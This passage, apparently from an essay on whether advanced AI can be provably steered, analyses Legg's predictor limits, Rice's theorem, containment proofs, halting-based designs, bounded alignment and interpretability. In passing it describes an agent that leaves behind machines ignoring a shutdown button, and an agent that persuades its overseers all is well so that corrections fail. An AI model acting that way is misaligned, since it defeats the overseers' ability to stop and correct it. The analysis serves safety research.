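Legg therefore asked for less. He considered predictors that learn every sequence of complexity at most n. Suppose p is one of them. It never learns its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the complexity of the defeating sequence is at most K(p) + c, and therefore

K(p) > n − c

If c were 200 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would need a description longer than 999,800 bits. This bound holds even with unlimited computing time and data.

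A predictor of nearly that length does exist. Legg builds it from the list of all programs of at most n bits. Some of these programs write bits forever, and the rest halt or get stuck after writing finitely many. The predictor stores h, the number that write forever. After seeing k bits, it runs all the listed programs in parallel until h of them have each written k + 1 bits. It then finds the first of those h whose output matches the k bits and guesses that program's next bit. For large enough k, the h programs that reach k + 1 bits are exactly the ones that write forever. One of them writes the true sequence, and enough data will rule out any that write something else.

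Storing h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits. For n = 1,000 that is 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the program.

So nearly all the predictor's length is in the number h, which it needs to determine when to stop waiting. If it waits for a program that is stuck, it never makes a prediction, and if it stops too early, it may miss the right program. No algorithm can compute h for every n, because such an algorithm would also determine which programs run forever. Observing the sequence doesn't reveal h either. Legg infers that the extra length in a powerful predictor must be special information of this sort, which no one can learn from the data, rather than a store of facts about tires.

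The limit holds even if a predictor has to learn only one sequence. For every n, Legg constructs a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence's own complexity is only slightly above n. He starts with a master predictor that copies the guess of whichever short predictor has made the fewest mistakes so far. He then builds a sequence on which the master is wrong at every step. Since the master's guess is always the current leader's guess, the leader is also wrong at every step, and each short predictor makes infinitely many mistakes.

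### Powers that nobody can prove

Legg also proves a limit on what formal systems can prove. Take a formal system F, such as the standard axioms of set theory, and assume that everything it proves is true. A search program could go through all of F's proofs in order, stop at the first proof that a particular program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and print p. This search program is short because it needs only a fixed amount of code for the rules of F, plus the number n, which takes a little more than log₂ n bits.

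Suppose the fixed code takes 2,000 bits and n is a million. If the search succeeded, the search program would describe p in only slightly more than 2,000 bits. But p must have a complexity of about a million bits, so the search never succeeds, and F contains no such proof.

So beyond some value of n, F can't prove that any particular program has this power, although infinitely many programs do. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. His own construction is subject to the same limit. For n = 10,000, a mathematician can write down one candidate predictor for each possible value of h and prove that one of them works, but can't prove which.

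Legg concludes that highly general theories of prediction can't be elegant if they describe an algorithm someone could run. He also expects that the development of general predictors will at some point have to become mainly experimental. He extends both conclusions to reinforcement learners, which learn what to do from rewards. Such a learner has to predict which actions will bring reward, so very powerful ones must be complex, and nobody can discover extremely powerful ones by mathematics. Legg argues this briefly, without a separate proof, but the argument is easy to make precise. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess at the next bit of a sequence, and from some point on it collects every reward, then it has learned to predict the sequence.

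### Approximating the ideal

Every computable approximation to Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor loses the universal reliability that made the predictor an attractive ideal. A computer has to stop revising an estimate before it can use it. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is another computable predictor, so some computable sequence defeats it. Any computable predictor also counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's if one picks the universal machine to suit it, so the goal of approximating his predictor gives very little guidance in choosing one.

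Sterkenburg applies this to deep learning. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that neural networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a common compression method can describe briefly, and they likened this to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the comparison explains much. Every computable learning method has a bias that suits some data and not others, and he would rather researchers find out what bias neural networks have and where it fails.

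Guarantees do exist for learners with a limited set of hypotheses. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, set them beside the negative results. Suppose a learner starts with a list of possible sources for its data, gives each a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. If the true source is on the list with a starting probability of w, the learner's expected prediction error, added up over all time, is at most

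ln(1/w)

Here the error at each step is a squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. With w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total error is at most about 69, even if the data never end. This bound holds only if the true source is on the list. A list of all computable sources makes the learner uncomputable, and any list that a computer can handle leaves some sources out.

A different guarantee holds even if the truth is not on the list. Suppose a program combines the forecasts of 1,000 predictors, giving them equal weight at first and then shifting weight towards those that do well. The probability it gives to any sequence is at least 1/1,000 of the probability that any one of its predictors gives. Under the logarithmic loss used to train language models, its total loss is therefore at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, above that of the best predictor in the pool. This bound holds for every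 sequence, however long, and the proof assumes nothing about how the predictors work, so they could all be opaque neural networks. The bound is also consistent with Legg's theorem, because on a sequence that the combined program fails to predict, every predictor in the pool does about as badly as guessing.

### Sequences too slow to meet

The sequences that force a predictor to be long are very unusual because they take so many steps to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It takes the first program that reproduces all the bits so far and uses that program's next bit as its prediction. It doesn't need to store h, because the step limit determines when it stops running each program.

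Any program that writes a sequence that defeats all short predictors must therefore be extremely slow, taking at least 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth bit for infinitely many n. At 10¹⁸ steps per second, a computer would need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and about 42 billion years for 2¹²⁰. Legg accepts that such sequences are practically impossible to compute, and notes that limits growing even faster than 2ⁿ would give the same result. An AI that learns from text, cameras and stock prices will presumably never encounter one, unless nature carries out computations that no feasible computer could.

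The short predictor in Legg's proof is far too slow for engineers to use. After only 100 bits, it must run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or more than 10⁶⁰ steps in all.

Legg also notes that analogous limits hold when complexity includes computing time, since flipping the predictor's output bit takes hardly any time. If a predictor answers within T steps, the program that defeats it needs only c more bits of code and slightly more than T steps per bit of output. So if the predictor learns every sequence that programs of up to n bits can write at that slightly slower pace, it must itself be at least about n bits long. A predictor that is both short and fast will therefore fail on some sequence that is also simple and quick to compute. This version is much more relevant to real machines.

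How much this failure matters depends on which sequence the predictor fails on. The program that generates the sequence contains a copy of the predictor, so an AI might well face such a sequence if an opponent had its code. It is less likely to face one when forecasting the weather, which doesn't contain a copy of its model.

Real systems also fail on far easier sequences and are useful anyway. GPT-3 reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time. If every 3,000th token in a sequence is a 1 and all the others are 0, GPT-3's input will often contain only 0s, which don't show whether a 1 is due next. GPT-3 can therefore never learn the sequence, although a program of a few lines can generate it. This means GPT-3 lacks the power that Legg defines even for small n. Using his theorem against premise 4 requires showing that an AI capable enough to matter needs that power, which presumably no human has either.

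Legg looked for a more realistic version of the problem. If only the time or memory for generating the sequences is limited, the problem becomes trivial, because his slow predictor can learn them all. He thought it reasonable to restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and to ask how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it does. He expected this version to be much harder to analyze.

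Wyeth cites Legg's theorem in his argument that learning turns short algorithms into noise. He also cites a theorem that Manuel Blum published in 1967. Blum proved that for any computable speedup, such as from T steps to log₂ T, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program has another program that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. If one program takes a million steps on a large input, the faster one typically takes about 20. There is an even faster program than that one, and so on without end. Since there are only finitely many programs below any given length, the faster programs must eventually become longer.

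A self-improving system that worked on such a problem could rewrite itself forever. But Blum's theorem doesn't show that prediction or planning is a problem of this type, and many particular problems may still have a best program. A safety proof also doesn't require the fastest program, since engineers could stop at one that is fast enough and prove things about it.

### Before and after learning

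A commenter replying to Byrnes's question about inscrutability cited Legg's paper for the claim that a computable learner can predict complex sequences only if it is equally complex. The commenter concluded that AI will inevitably become more complicated as it improves, and that its learned parts will become harder to interpret.

As stated, the claim is false. The predictor that always guesses 0 learns the million coin tosses followed by zeros, and it is about as simple as a program can be. The conclusion about learned parts doesn't follow either, because Legg's bound applies to a program before it has seen any data. A predictor that looks for repeating blocks might need perhaps a few thousand bits of code. If it reads a random million-bit block that repeats forever, it can store the block and predict perfectly from then on. Its code and memory together then hold more than a million bits.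 Legg's theorem doesn't require or limit this growth, so the claim that learned systems must become huge and unreadable needs a different argument.

The same confusion affects a related argument, that complexity prevents an AI from improving itself. In the discussion under *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, one reply points out that the argument concerns a program that writes its successor before observing the world. Another objects that such an argument could also prove absurdities, such as that evolution is impossible or that a child can't learn as its brain grows.

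One could instead treat a trained network, with its weights frozen, as the starting program. GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. The theorem then implies that GPT-3 must fail to learn some sequences whose complexity is far above 2.8 trillion bits. This limit is real, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 needs so many weights to write an essay.

A long program can still be easy to understand. *Complexity and Intelligence*, a post about Gödel-inspired objections to self-improving minds, warns that the word "complexity" suggests a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears. Legg's near-optimal predictor is complex only in that it is long. When n is a million, it consists of a short, clear program and a million-bit number. A competent programmer could explain every line of the code, but nobody could check the number.

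The commenter also thought that Legg's paper had predicted much of why MIRI's efforts didn't work, since a computable theory of learning turned out to be far more complicated than people had expected. This is partly right, because researchers who began with ideal agents with unlimited computing power hoped to carry their results over to real machines, and Legg proved that the full generality can't carry over. But the obstacles that MIRI's researchers described, such as Löb's theorem and the incentives around a shutdown button, don't depend on how long a predictor has to be.

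### Which proofs the theorem rules out

The unprovable statements in Legg's theorem all have the form "this program learns every sequence up to complexity n." Many safety proofs don't involve such a statement. For example, the proof that the delivery robot's program keeps to its speed limit and obeys the stop signals it reads would be the same if the network contained one of Legg's powerful predictors, even though nobody could prove how powerful the predictor was.

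Legg's result is more likely to rule out proofs that an agent will pursue a chosen goal *well*. A theorem about pointing must show that the agent's shortfall is at most ε in every environment in its class M. Suppose M includes, for every sequence of complexity up to 10,000, an endless game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct guess at the next bit. An agent whose total shortfall never exceeds ε makes at most ε mistakes in each game. A proof of the theorem would therefore also prove that the agent learns to predict all these sequences, and no such proof exists if Legg's estimate of the threshold is right.

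Designers can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller M, such as the traffic patterns of one city. A short theory might then describe the agent accurately, and the designers might be able to prove that the agent pursues its goals well in M. But the proof would not cover environments outside M, and an AI that works in the open world is likely to encounter some.

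## Unpredictable and undecidable behaviour

Even some one-line programs seem to be computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no quicker way to find out what they do than to run them. If a capable agent is also irreducible, people can't work out everything it will do in advance. They may still be able to prove that they can steer it, depending on what the proof has to establish.

### Rule 30

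In the early 1980s Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who later founded a software company, studied the 256 simplest programs of a type called cellular automata. The one he numbered Rule 30 works on a row of squares, each black or white. The colour of a square in the next row depends on the three squares above it: the one directly above and that one's left and right neighbours. If the square above left is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the square above left is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white. A single black square gives these first five rows:

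```
. . . . # . . . .
. . . # # # . . .
. . # # . . # . .
. # # . # # # # .
# # . . # . . . #
```

The middle column starts black, black, white, black, black. Further down it looks like a series of coin tosses, and for many years the program Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate random integers. The obvious way to find the middle square of row one million is to work through the hundreds of billions of squares above it. Nobody has found a good shortcut or proved that none exists. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, nobody even knows whether the middle column ever starts to repeat.

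Other questions about Rule 30 are easy. The outermost square at each end of the pattern is always black, because the three squares above it have the same colours in every row. We therefore know the colour of the last square in row one million without computing the earlier rows.

In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for this sort of predictability on a larger scale. They grouped the squares of cellular automata into blocks and searched for simpler rules that the blocks would follow. They found such rules even for an automaton that can carry out any computation.

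A coarse prediction is useful only if it answers a question that people care about. Rule 146 is an example that can be checked by hand. A new square is black if all three squares above it are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. A random first row leads to an irregular pattern, but we can divide each row into blocks of three and track only which blocks are completely black. Three black squares in a row can come only from five black squares above them, those only from seven, and those only from nine. So a block is completely black three rows later if and only if it and both its neighbours are completely black now. This coarse rule is exact, but from a random start it soon predicts only that no block is completely black.

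### Control without prediction

Engineers often control things they can't predict. Suppose a delivery robot is x metres from the middle of a path. Every second its steering halves the distance, and then a gust of wind moves the robot by d metres:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + d(t), with d(t) always between −1 and 1

Suppose Rule 30 determines the gusts, with d = 1 for each black square in the middle column and d = −1 for each white one. A robot that starts 10 metres off the middle then moves to 6, 4, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and −0.06 metres. Predicting its exact position a million seconds later is about as hard as predicting Rule 30.

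But a bound on the position takes two lines to prove. The new distance is at most half the old distance plus 1, so a robot within 2 metres of the middle stays within 2 metres. If it is further away, the part of the distance beyond 2 metres at least halves every second. A robot that starts 100 metres away is therefore within 2.1 metres after ten seconds, even if an enemy who knows everything about the robot chooses the gusts.

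More generally, if a fraction a of the distance remains after each correction and no gust exceeds D, the robot settles within

D / (1 − a)

of the middle, or as close to that range as anyone likes. The proof needs a to be below 1 and D to be fixed. If the gusts could grow with the distance, up to 0.6 times x, the worst case would multiply the distance by 1.1 every second and the robot could drift away without limit.

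### Rice's theorem

Irreducible processes take a long time to predict. For *undecidable* questions, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Alan Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to nearly every question about what programs do. Let P be a property of a program's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs. If some programs have P and others lack it, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has P.

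The proof turns a test for P into a test for halting. Assume that a program that runs forever without any output lacks P. (If it has P, use the opposite property, since a test for one is also a test for the other.) Let G be a program that has P. To find out whether some program M halts on an input i, write a new program Q that does two things:

1. It runs M on i and ignores the result.
2. It then runs G on whatever input Q itself received.

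If M halts, Q behaves exactly like G and has P. If M never halts, Q never reaches its second step, so it gives no output and lacks P. Testing Q for P would therefore show whether M halts, but Turing proved that no test can do this for every M and i.

Nayebi's result about checking agents for corrigibility is of the same kind. Rice's theorem likewise allows proofs about particular programs, as well as tests that sometimes return "don't know".

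### A perfect test for harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) applies the halting problem to AI safety. It defines a superintelligent machine as containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. The proof works like Nayebi's. It uses a program that runs an arbitrary program T in isolation and, if T finishes, carries out an instruction called HarmHumans. A perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is impossible.

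The theorem depends heavily on the requirement that the strategy let every harmless program act. A strategy that never runs any program is safe but useless. A better one runs only programs that come with a proof of safety, which means blocking some harmless ones. The theorem doesn't show how much useful work would be lost as a result.

In their example, a guard could also watch the program and stop it when it reaches HarmHumans, without knowing beforehand whether it ever would. This works because the harm is a single labelled instruction. A real AI might do harm with a message that looks innocent, and the guard would have to recognise the danger in time. This serious problem comes from the difficulty of specifying harm, and it would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

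Alfonseca and colleagues thought that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, could not help because it works only for restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. In their view, a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because Python can also express any computation, yet one can prove that a particular three-line Python program finishes. Their point about the world is stronger, since a proof about an AI's effects needs assumptions about its surroundings that may turn out to be false.

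They also compare containment with the busy beaver problem, which asks which halting machine of a given size writes the most marks on a blank tape. No algorithm solves it for all sizes. About 40 machines with five working states were still unresolved when they wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases, checked the proof by computer, and confirmed that no halting machine of this size runs longer than the old record of 47,176,870 steps. So people can answer a question for every member of a large finite class even when the general question is undecidable.

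### Unpredictability as a condition of agency

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that unpredictability is part of what makes something an agent. In this model, an autonomous agent has internal states that don't depend only on its present input, generates actions from its own logic, and can read from and write to its environment. If it can also pursue arbitrary goals, its goal could be to simulate a universal Turing machine, using the environment as memory. Determining whether it will ever reach its "finished" state is then the halting problem, which no outside observer has a method to solve in every case. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* likewise claims that any sufficiently powerful AI will be irreducible and unpredictable.

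By the same reasoning, a clerk with a pencil and unlimited paper is undecidable, because the clerk could carry out any computation by hand. There is no general way to determine whether the clerk's calculations will end, but the clerk can still leave when the fire alarm rings. An agent could similarly check for a stop signal after every step of a calculation that may never finish, and its builders could prove that it makes these checks.

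Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility also has a flaw. It requires the shortest description of a process's output, given its input, to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process is a program that produces the output from the input, so the shortest description can't be much longer than that program. Suppose a program for Rule 30 is 1,000 bits long. Given the input one million, it runs for more than a million steps, but about 1,000 bits are enough to describe its output. Rule 30 therefore fails the definition, as does every deterministic program that runs for many more steps than its length in bits.

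Anyone using Azadi's theorem against provable steering faces another difficulty. Azadi holds that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, and that safety should therefore rest on external controls and rigorous verification. It is hard to see why the theorem would exempt AI systems, since its definition of autonomy includes nothing that a computer program couldn't have.

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, notices a tension between this view and the idea of an agent as an optimiser. An ideal optimiser always acts rationally, so it seems predictable, which would mean it isn't an agent by Azadi's standard. Kapelko replies that predicting an agent requires knowing its whole past experience as well as its formula. A simpler answer may be that an optimiser's actions can be unpredictable even when their outcome is predictable. For example,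 a weak player can't predict the moves of a strong chess program but can predict that it will win.

### Machines built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Rice's theorem but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Although no test can sort all possible AIs into aligned and misaligned ones, engineers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems if they start with a finite set of parts proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment.

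Their simplest case is a neural network without loops, which always finishes after a fixed number of arithmetic steps. If its input has L bits, one could run it on all 2^L inputs and pass every output to a *judge*, a function that returns "true" for acceptable outputs. This would prove whether every output is acceptable, but nobody could do it for a language model. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a 2,048-token window, which allows more than 10^9,600 different inputs.

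Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The system runs the judge on each output as it appears and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless dummy answer. Every output then satisfies the judge, whatever the network has learned. They accept that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

An AI agent brings the loops back, because it calls a network again and again and may never stop. A judge of single outputs also can't guarantee that a long series of acceptable outputs has an acceptable result. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. Another of their proposals is a utility function with a cost for time:

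U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that grows until it exceeds every possible reward. If rewards never exceed 10 and each minute subtracts 0.1, an agent that runs for more than 100 minutes always ends with a negative score. The counter is safer because the penalty works only if the agent maximises U. Even then, the agent might start other programs that keep running after it stops, like the building-site agent of Soares and colleagues, which leaves behind machines that ignore the shutdown button.

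Guaranteed halting does not make every other property decidable, contrary to what Melo and colleagues claim. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs some program T for n steps, and misbehaves if T has finished by then. It halts for every n, but it misbehaves for some n if and only if T eventually halts. A test for misbehaviour would again solve the halting problem. Their claim holds if the inputs also have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many cases to check.

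Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about their behaviour is decidable. This helps little in practice, because a memory of one million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible states. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a check would need to cover at most about 2^80 steps. They acknowledge that a machine that halts may still be misaligned.

### The Collatz loop

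People can fail to prove how a program will behave even when it is only a few lines long. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until the number is 1. Starting from 7, it gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and reaches a maximum of 9,232. The Collatz conjecture states that every starting number eventually reaches 1. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems." Computers have confirmed the conjecture for every number up to 10^20, but ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems, listed the full conjecture as open in September 2026.

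Now suppose that a careless programmer puts this loop into the delivery robot:

```
n ← number on the parcel
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n ← n / 2
    else: n ← 3n + 1
check the stop signal
```

Proving that the robot always reaches the stop signal, whatever number is on the parcel, would require proving the Collatz conjecture. A partial result wouldn't be enough, because the owner needs the robot to stop for every parcel. ProofAtlas, for example, presents a proof, still under review, that a fixed positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, which is about 145 steps when n is a million.

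There are two easy repairs. The owner could allow only parcel numbers of up to 20 digits, all of which computers have already checked. Or the programmer could end the loop after 10,000 steps, whatever n is by then. The robot would then provably reach the stop signal even if the Collatz conjecture is false.

No general method could replace such repairs. In 1972 the mathematician John Conway proved that no algorithm can settle all problems of a broader type that includes Collatz's. Programmers who need guarantees therefore restrict what they write. *The Power of 10* (2006), a set of rules for safety-critical code by Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, requires every loop to have a fixed upper limit on its repetitions that a checking tool can easily prove. This rule bans the Collatz loop and many harmless ones. Programmers accept it because they can usually rewrite a banned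 loop without making the program less useful.

The same principle answers much of the argument from undecidability. Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle any program, but builders can choose to write only programs they know how to check. The open question is how much capability they would lose by doing so. A programmer can easily limit how long a loop runs, but nobody knows how to restrict the weights of a large network so that they provably express an acceptable goal.

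### Agents as complex adaptive systems

A less formal argument starts from the third kind of complexity, a whole made up of many adapting parts. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that an AI with general intelligence will always be a complex adaptive system, and that people should expect only *bounded alignment* from it, meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved humans and trained animals.

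Minai begins by listing thirteen attributes that he thinks a useful general agent needs, including autonomy, goals of its own, creativity and lifelong learning. He thinks even a robot waiter would need them all, which seems too strong. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is correct, though very hard to read. Such work is demanding and creative, but it doesn't obviously require lifelong learning or goals of one's own. Companies may still build agents with all thirteen attributes, and the rest of Minai's argument would apply to those.

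Such an agent's behaviour would emerge from its interaction with a complex, changing world. Minai infers that nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet or predict whether it will behave well in each. But some guarantees don't require anyone to anticipate situations. The delivery robot keeps to its speed limit even on streets its programmers never imagined, because the proof doesn't depend on which streets it uses.

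The agent's values would emerge in the same way, and Minai expects experience to change them, so any "factory settings" for good behaviour might not last. This is a strong objection to guarantees that depend on what the agent values, such as Nayebi's ranked scores, but a weaker one to a mechanism that learning cannot alter. Minai recommends immutable built-in features that limit or expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous, yet he dismisses kill switches as counterproductive and futile. He needs to explain why an agent that can't remove the built-in features could always defeat a kill switch.

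He also sees a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the imagination that helps an agent solve problems would also help it deceive people. An agent that is able to do harm is not necessarily disposed to do it, but the ability makes its safety much harder to prove. For example, it is much easier to prove that a calculator will never deceive anyone than to prove the same of an agent that knows how.

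Finally, Minai points out that people disagree about values and can't state them precisely, so there is no single target to align an agent with. This makes it harder to align an agent with "human values", but it doesn't make it harder to define what it means for a machine to stop.

Minai argues by analogy to humans and animals, without a theorem or an experiment, and the analogies don't show that "almost always acceptable" would be good enough. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, 99.9% of them acceptable, makes one unacceptable decision a day. That may be tolerable in a colleague, but a million copies would make a million unacceptable decisions a day, and Minai expects millions or even billions of agents. Bounded alignment limits how often things go wrong, but for preventing a catastrophe it matters more to limit how severe the failures can be, as the bound on the robot's position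 does.

### What people want as a bound or a path

Whether unpredictability rules out provable steering depends on whether steering is like keeping the robot within 2 metres of the middle of the path or like predicting its exact position.

Suppose people ask an agent to organise a conference. They can limit its spending to €50,000, require approval before it signs a contract, and require it to stop within a second of a command. People could prove that the agent stays within these bounds without knowing which actions it will take. But whether the conference is what they wanted depends on details such as whom the agent invites and what its emails promise. One tactless sentence can offend the main speaker, and changing that sentence hardly affects anything the limits cover. In this respect, doing what people want is more like the exact path than like a bound.

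A theorem about pointing would still not have to predict every sentence the agent writes, because it only bounds the agent's shortfall. Unpredictable moves cause no difficulty in chess because the rules define the score. But nobody can write down a score for the conference that captures everything the organisers care about. The obstacle is this missing specification, which would remain even if the agent were perfectly predictable.

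People can partly make up for a missing specification by watching the agent and correcting it, as when they object to a sentence in a draft and the agent changes it. The error limit D/(1 − a) gives a rough idea of how this feedback control could fail. Here D is the most error the agent can add between corrections, and a is the fraction of the error that remains after each correction. A more capable agent can do more between corrections, which raises D. If people understand less of what it has done, or if it persuades them that all is well, each correction removes less of the error and a moves towards 1. With D = 1 and a = 0.5, the error stays within 2. With D = 10 and a = 0.9, the limit is 100, and when a reaches 1 there is no limit.

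## Whether knowledge of the world makes capable systems opaque

People correct an agent badly when they don't understand what it has done, and they understand very little of what happens inside a large neural network. An equally capable system that was easier to understand would also be easier to correct, but 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that engineers probably can't build one. In his view, neural networks are hard to understand because they contain so much knowledge of the world, and any other system containing as much would be just as hard to understand.

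### The case for giant matrices

1a3orn starts from the claim that general intelligence is probably *connectionist*, meaning that it needs a huge number of simple, uniform, connected units. Intelligent animals have large numbers of neurons. Heavy heads would hinder flying species, but evolution could shrink their neurons and pack more into the same space. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and then fairly simple neural networks beat those programs within a few years. 1a3orn grants that this isn't proof. The evidence from animals is weaker than the evidence from engineering, because even distantly related intelligent species inherited neurons from common ancestors, so evolution was always building on the same kind of cell.

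1a3orn then compares the connectionist systems known to be possible. Biological neurons fire at irregular times rather than in step, which makes them very hard to analyse. If a machine stored its weights in physical components, measuring even one connection could take a lot of work. With a digital network, anyone who has the file can read or change any weight and run the same input again. He is clearly right that this makes digital networks the easiest of the known options to study. But more readable connectionist systems may be possible, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

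His main claim is that capable models are hard to understand because of their subject matter. An image network builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Text can be about anything that exists, once existed or couldn't exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent far more, whatever its design. As evidence that the matrices themselves aren't the obstacle, he notes that researchers have reverse-engineered some small networks, edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and redirected a maze-solving agent by changing a single *activation*, a value the network computes as it runs.

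The argument makes it plausible that a capable model must be large, but size isn't the only thing that makes a model hard to read. Suppose a network has to keep track of a tree, a river and a road, and has only two numbers for the job:

| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 |
| River | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Road | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first number falls for both rivers and roads, and the second rises for rivers and falls for roads, so neither number stands for one thing. A network with three numbers could use one for each thing. It would contain the same information and be trivial to read. Many researchers think large networks pack concepts together as the two-number network does, but on a vast scale, which they call *superposition*. How much a system must represent depends on the world, which therefore sets a minimum difficulty for reading it. The system's design and training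 also affect how it stores that information, and nobody knows how far above the minimum today's networks are.

1a3orn also imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of observations and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable. Johannes Kepler soon used those tables to discover the laws of planetary motion. This gives some hope of understanding language models, but Kepler succeeded because the planets follow a few short laws. If a language model's contents also followed from a few short laws, a much more readable model would probably exist, and 1a3orn doubts that one does.

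### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the best-known attempt to give a readable system broad knowledge. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, and his team wrote down common sense as statements in logic. Lenat (1995) gives examples too obvious to be printed in an encyclopedia, such as that a person has to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Once Cyc had enough of these statements, Lenat expected it to learn by reading texts and running its own scientific experiments.

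In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and perhaps twice as many. Liu (2025) reports in *Obituary for Cyc* that the project eventually reached about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, without the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting.

Cyc's appeal was that people could follow its reasoning. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that a user can inspect every step of an argument and the source of each fact in it. The drawback is that automatic reasoning becomes far too slow if the logic is rich enough to express anything one can say in English. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc's engineers found ways around this, and propose combining systems like Cyc with language models. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how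 Cyc found possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other. An auditor who doubted this could find the rule Cyc had used and consider whether it applied.

The reasons Cyc failed are less clear. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complaining that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other researchers because it was a closed system. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) blames a focus on facts rather than on systems that act in the world and pursue goals. Meanwhile, other researchers made rapid progress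 on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as translation and speech understanding. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) attributes much of this progress to neural networks, but also to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things and are close to Lenat's early vision.

Cyc also shows that a system can be too big for anyone to read even when each line is readable. Reading 30 million assertions at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 42 years. That supports 1a3orn's view that broad knowledge is hard to survey in any form. But an auditor who wants to check one conclusion needs only the assertions that led to it, which Cyc can list and a neural network cannot.

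### The Bitter Lesson and Stockfish

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he wrote, the methods that eventually worked best were search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power. He also concluded that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, so people should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. His argument suggests that what a capable system knows has no short description, but he expects the methods that produce this knowledge to be fairly simple.

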